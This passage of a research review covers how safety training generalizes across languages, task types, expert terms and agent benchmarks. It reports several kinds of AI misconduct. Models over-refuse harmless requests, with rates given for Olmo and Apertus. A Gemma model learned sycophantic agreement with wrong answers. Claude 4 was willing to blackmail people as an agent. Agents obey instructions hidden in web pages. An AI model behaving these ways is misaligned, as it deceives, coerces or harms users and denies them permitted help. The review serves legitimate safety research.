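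The researchers trained models on data in 44 languages and tested them in those languages and 16 others. The figures exclude English and show the percentage of translated harmful requests that drew a harmful answer.

| Model | Training languages, before | Training languages, after | Held-out languages, before | Held-out languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |
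| Apertus-8B | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 3.3 |

The benefit reached the held-out languages almost in full. Similarity to training languages can't fully explain this. Some held-out languages do have close relatives in the training data, as Galician does in Portuguese, but Llama's rate of harmful answers also fell from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque, which has no known relatives, and from 21.3% to 2.2% in Georgian. Hausa, also held out, improved less, and after training the three models still gave harmful answers to between 3.6% and 6.9% of Hausa requests. Including a language in training didn't guarantee improvement, since Olmo's rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%.

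This is strong evidence of transfer between languages, but it comes from a very large dataset. The training mixture had about 409,000 safety examples, roughly half of them harmless requests, and it started from 44 languages. The result doesn't show how far 1,000 English examples would reach. Tests of finished models suggest that English results don't reliably predict results in other languages. Olmo-3.1-32B gave no harmful answers to 200 English requests but answered 13.7% of the translated versions harmfully. Llama-3.3-70B did worse in English, with 13.0% harmful answers compared with 5.3% in translation.

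The training also lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 84.0% to 68.5%. Over-refusal outside English rose from 2.7% to 19.8% for Olmo but fell from 10.3% to 6.3% for Apertus. Some of those refusals may have been right, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

### Wording and structure

Testers can also keep a template's sentence fixed and change only the words in its gaps. Depending on the model, 60% to 100% of all unsafe answers came from templates that drew unsafe answers with some fillings but not others. A tester who tried one filling per template would have missed about half of the templates that could draw a harmful answer. With the rest of the wording fixed, harmful requests succeeded about as often with local references as with generic terms, but of the requests that succeeded with at least one of the two, fewer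 than half succeeded with both. A dataset could therefore include the right topic, language and sentence but still miss the noun that causes the failure.

In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) give a general account of failures like these. They compare inputs that mean the same thing but differ in structure, such as a single message and the same text split over several messages, typed words and a picture of those words, or an English text and its translation. A model generalizes fully across two such forms if a safe response to one guarantees a safe response to the other. In the models they tested, which were from 2024 and earlier, the same content could get a safe answer in one form and a harmful answer in another.

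"Guarantees" is a high standard, since a single exception breaks it. But the definition is more practical than a list of topics, because a tester can create the second form from the first and attribute any difference to the structure. The definition covers only changes that preserve meaning, so it doesn't apply to every axis in the grid. For example, asking a model to translate a threat is a different request from asking it to write one.

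Broomfield and colleagues also suggest a way to avoid filling the grid. Their guardrail has a model rewrite each input as a plain English instruction before the safety decision. In their tests, it made the models refuse significantly more harmful inputs without refusing too many harmless ones. If the rewriting always worked, language, medium and conversation length would each shrink to one value, and 2,880 combinations would become 48. But the rewriting model has to interpret the input at least as well as the model it protects. If it translated a Hausa euphemism for suicide literally, the English version would look harmless.

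### Types of task

In 2024, most safety datasets consisted of writing requests. *Multitask Mayhem* (Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the caution models learned from such data extended to other tasks. The researchers wrote or collected 205 harmful prompts, about 50 each for writing, coding, translation and classification. They then trained models on 1,000 harmless examples of a single task, either summarising, coding, translation or classification. They also trained some versions on 200 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset, which consists of writing requests, and others on a similar number from their own dataset, which covers all four types of harmful task.

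The table gives the average percentage of harmful prompts that the four versions of each model answered.

| Model and safety data | Writing | Coding | Translation | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 1 | 47 | 77 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, writing only | 0 | 18 | 53 | 43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all four tasks | 0 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, none | 2 | 19 | 93 | 63 |
| GPT-4o-mini, writing only | 1 | 3 | 53 | 13 |
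| GPT-4o-mini, all four tasks | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The writing examples helped with every other task, but both models still answered about half of the harmful translation prompts. The mixed set closed most of that gap without more examples. These models are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones. The comparison between the two safety datasets is still useful because a few hundred examples failed on a type of task they left out, and a similar number succeeded once it was included.

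Topic probably explains some of the difference between the columns. The translation and classification prompts came largely from collections of hateful or stereotyped statements, while Jan and colleagues based the coding prompts on common malware attacks. Whether a model should refuse to translate a hateful sentence is also debatable, since a content moderator may need to know what it says. The researchers checked helpfulness on ordinary tasks, such as translating harmless French text, so their results don't show whether the mixed set also made the models refuse requests like the moderator's.

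### Expert knowledge

Technical vocabulary can also make a familiar harm look unfamiliar. *SoSBench* tests this with 500 prompts in each of six fields. It draws hazardous substances and concepts from official regulations and adds other names for them, so a prompt might use a chemical formula or trade name instead of the common name.

GPT-4.1 broke the benchmark's safety policy on 50% of these prompts, though it could score as low as zero on an older test of plain harmful requests. Its rate ranged from 31% in chemistry to 85% in pharmacology. GPT-5 had a lower overall rate of 20%, but reached 42% in pharmacology. Pharmacology had the highest rate for 24 of the 26 model configurations. Specialist models were no safer, and one trained on biomedical text broke the policy 92% of the time.

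These models date from 2025 and earlier, and the benchmark's makers made it hard by leaving out prompts that none of three small models would answer harmfully. The scores by field also don't isolate the effect of expert language, because they don't compare the same request in plain and technical words. Many of the pharmacology prompts concern making controlled drugs, which any harm taxonomy would include. A model might fail on these prompts because it doesn't recognise the drug's name, or because its training had few examples about drugs at all. A developer would need to know which, since more drug examples in everyday language would fix only the second problem.

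### Agents

An agent can cause harm even when nobody has asked for it, for instance by obeying instructions hidden in a web page. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies an agent's failures on three axes: the source of the risk (eight categories), what the agent did wrong (14) and the harm that resulted (ten).

The benchmark's axes together make 1,120 combinations. It has 497 records of unsafe behaviour, each with one label on each axis, so it can fill at most 44% of them. A safety dataset made of ordinary harmful requests would cover less, because its risks all come from the user's instructions, which account for only two of the eight sources of risk. The others include false information, a tool with a misleading description and the agent's own bad reasoning.

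As with long lists of harm categories, labels this detailed are not very reliable. People agreed only 67% of the time on how an agent had failed, and a full review of the benchmark changed 165 detailed labels.

*ATBench* tests models that judge records of an agent's behaviour, so its results concern recognising failures rather than avoiding them. GPT-5.4 spotted 87% of the unsafe records but identified the source of the risk in only 34%. Training a small model on 2,000 further synthetic records raised its accuracy on a different benchmark of real records from 81.0% to 87.6%, so the improvement in recognition evidently carried over to new situations. Better recognition may not lead to safer behaviour, because models that can identify an unsafe action sometimes take it anyway.

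Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, describe that gap in SafePro, a test of professional tasks in which most models behaved unsafely around half the time or more. They surveyed 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour and ran 12 models on four of them to see whether the benchmarks ranked the models alike. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's $W$, was 0.10 ($p = 0.94$). $W$ is 1 when all the rankings are identical and would average 0.25 for four unrelated rankings.

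A comparison of only 12 models can't rule out some agreement between the benchmarks, but there was no sign of any. One explanation is that the four benchmarks measure different things: obeying harmful requests, falling for hidden instructions and breaking rules to reach a goal. A model could easily be good at avoiding one of these and bad at avoiding another. The low figure means that a good score on one agent benchmark is weak evidence about the others, but it doesn't prove that safety fails to transfer between risks, because the benchmarks also differ in their tools, scoring and realism. According to the survey, counting the risks a benchmark covers can also overstate its depth, since a few incidental test cases are enough to count as partial coverage.

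### A small set that missed the context

A small dataset may also have to protect good behaviour while the model learns something else. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues began experiments on this in spring 2025, calling it selective generalization. They trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice. Such training tends to make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too. They tried to confine the bad behaviour to medicine using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies, which deliberately didn't cover all the contexts where the misbehaviour might appear.

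With the 300 examples mixed into the training data, the model learned to do well on them but did not become much better elsewhere. Giving them more weight eventually prevented the wider misbehaviour, but the model then learned less of what the main training was meant to teach. The researchers got better results by penalising the model for moving its output probabilities on the same examples away from those of the original model. This still left a trade-off between learning the task and staying well behaved.

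In another experiment, they trained a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. Users in the data sometimes proposed an answer, and it was always correct, so the model learned to agree with people even when they were wrong. Adding examples of correcting users about capital cities did not stop it from agreeing with wrong answers about divisors, even though the user held a false belief in both cases. Only examples about divisors stopped it.

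That result counts against the view that topic is the wrong axis. But it comes from one small model whose results varied widely between runs, and preventing an unwanted behavior from spreading may be harder than teaching a model to refuse.

A simpler experiment suggests that a little variety within one category can lead a model to treat a rule as general. The researchers taught a model a colour rule involving words from several categories, then changed the rule for one category, which made the model forget the original rule for all the others. Adding examples with one word from a second category barely improved accuracy on the categories still missing from the data, but adding examples with five words from that category did improve it. This result may not carry over from a colour rule to a harm such as self-harm. In the medical experiment, a more diverse safety dataset also did better than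 a narrower one, but the two datasets differed in other ways too.

### Which axes carry over

The evidence of transfer is strongest for language, at least for a model already trained in many languages. If a developer could leave language out of the grid, 288 combinations would remain, and 1,000 examples could cover each one three times. A few examples in each of several unrelated languages look like a better use of space than covering every harm category in each language, though the evidence doesn't justify using English alone.

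Safe behaviour carries over less reliably between types of task, and in LLaVA it hardly carried over from typed text to images. Ordinary chat training also left Claude 4 willing to blackmail people when it acted as an agent, although training on a small set of advice conversations later reduced this. None of this evidence shows whether training on single messages protects a model in long conversations, or whether refusals in everyday language extend to technical vocabulary. A developer should assume that these forms need their own examples.

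Developers may not need many examples to cover these gaps. The mixed set in *Multitask Mayhem* covered eight harm categories and four types of task, so a sample of about 200 examples had roughly six for each of the 32 combinations. It is unclear whether developers need examples of all 32. If translation examples about hate speech also made a model refuse to translate instructions for fraud, a few examples of each type of task would be enough, whatever their topic. To test this, researchers could include translation examples from only one harm category in the dataset and test the model on translation requests from the others. They could then repeat the experiment for images and long conversations.
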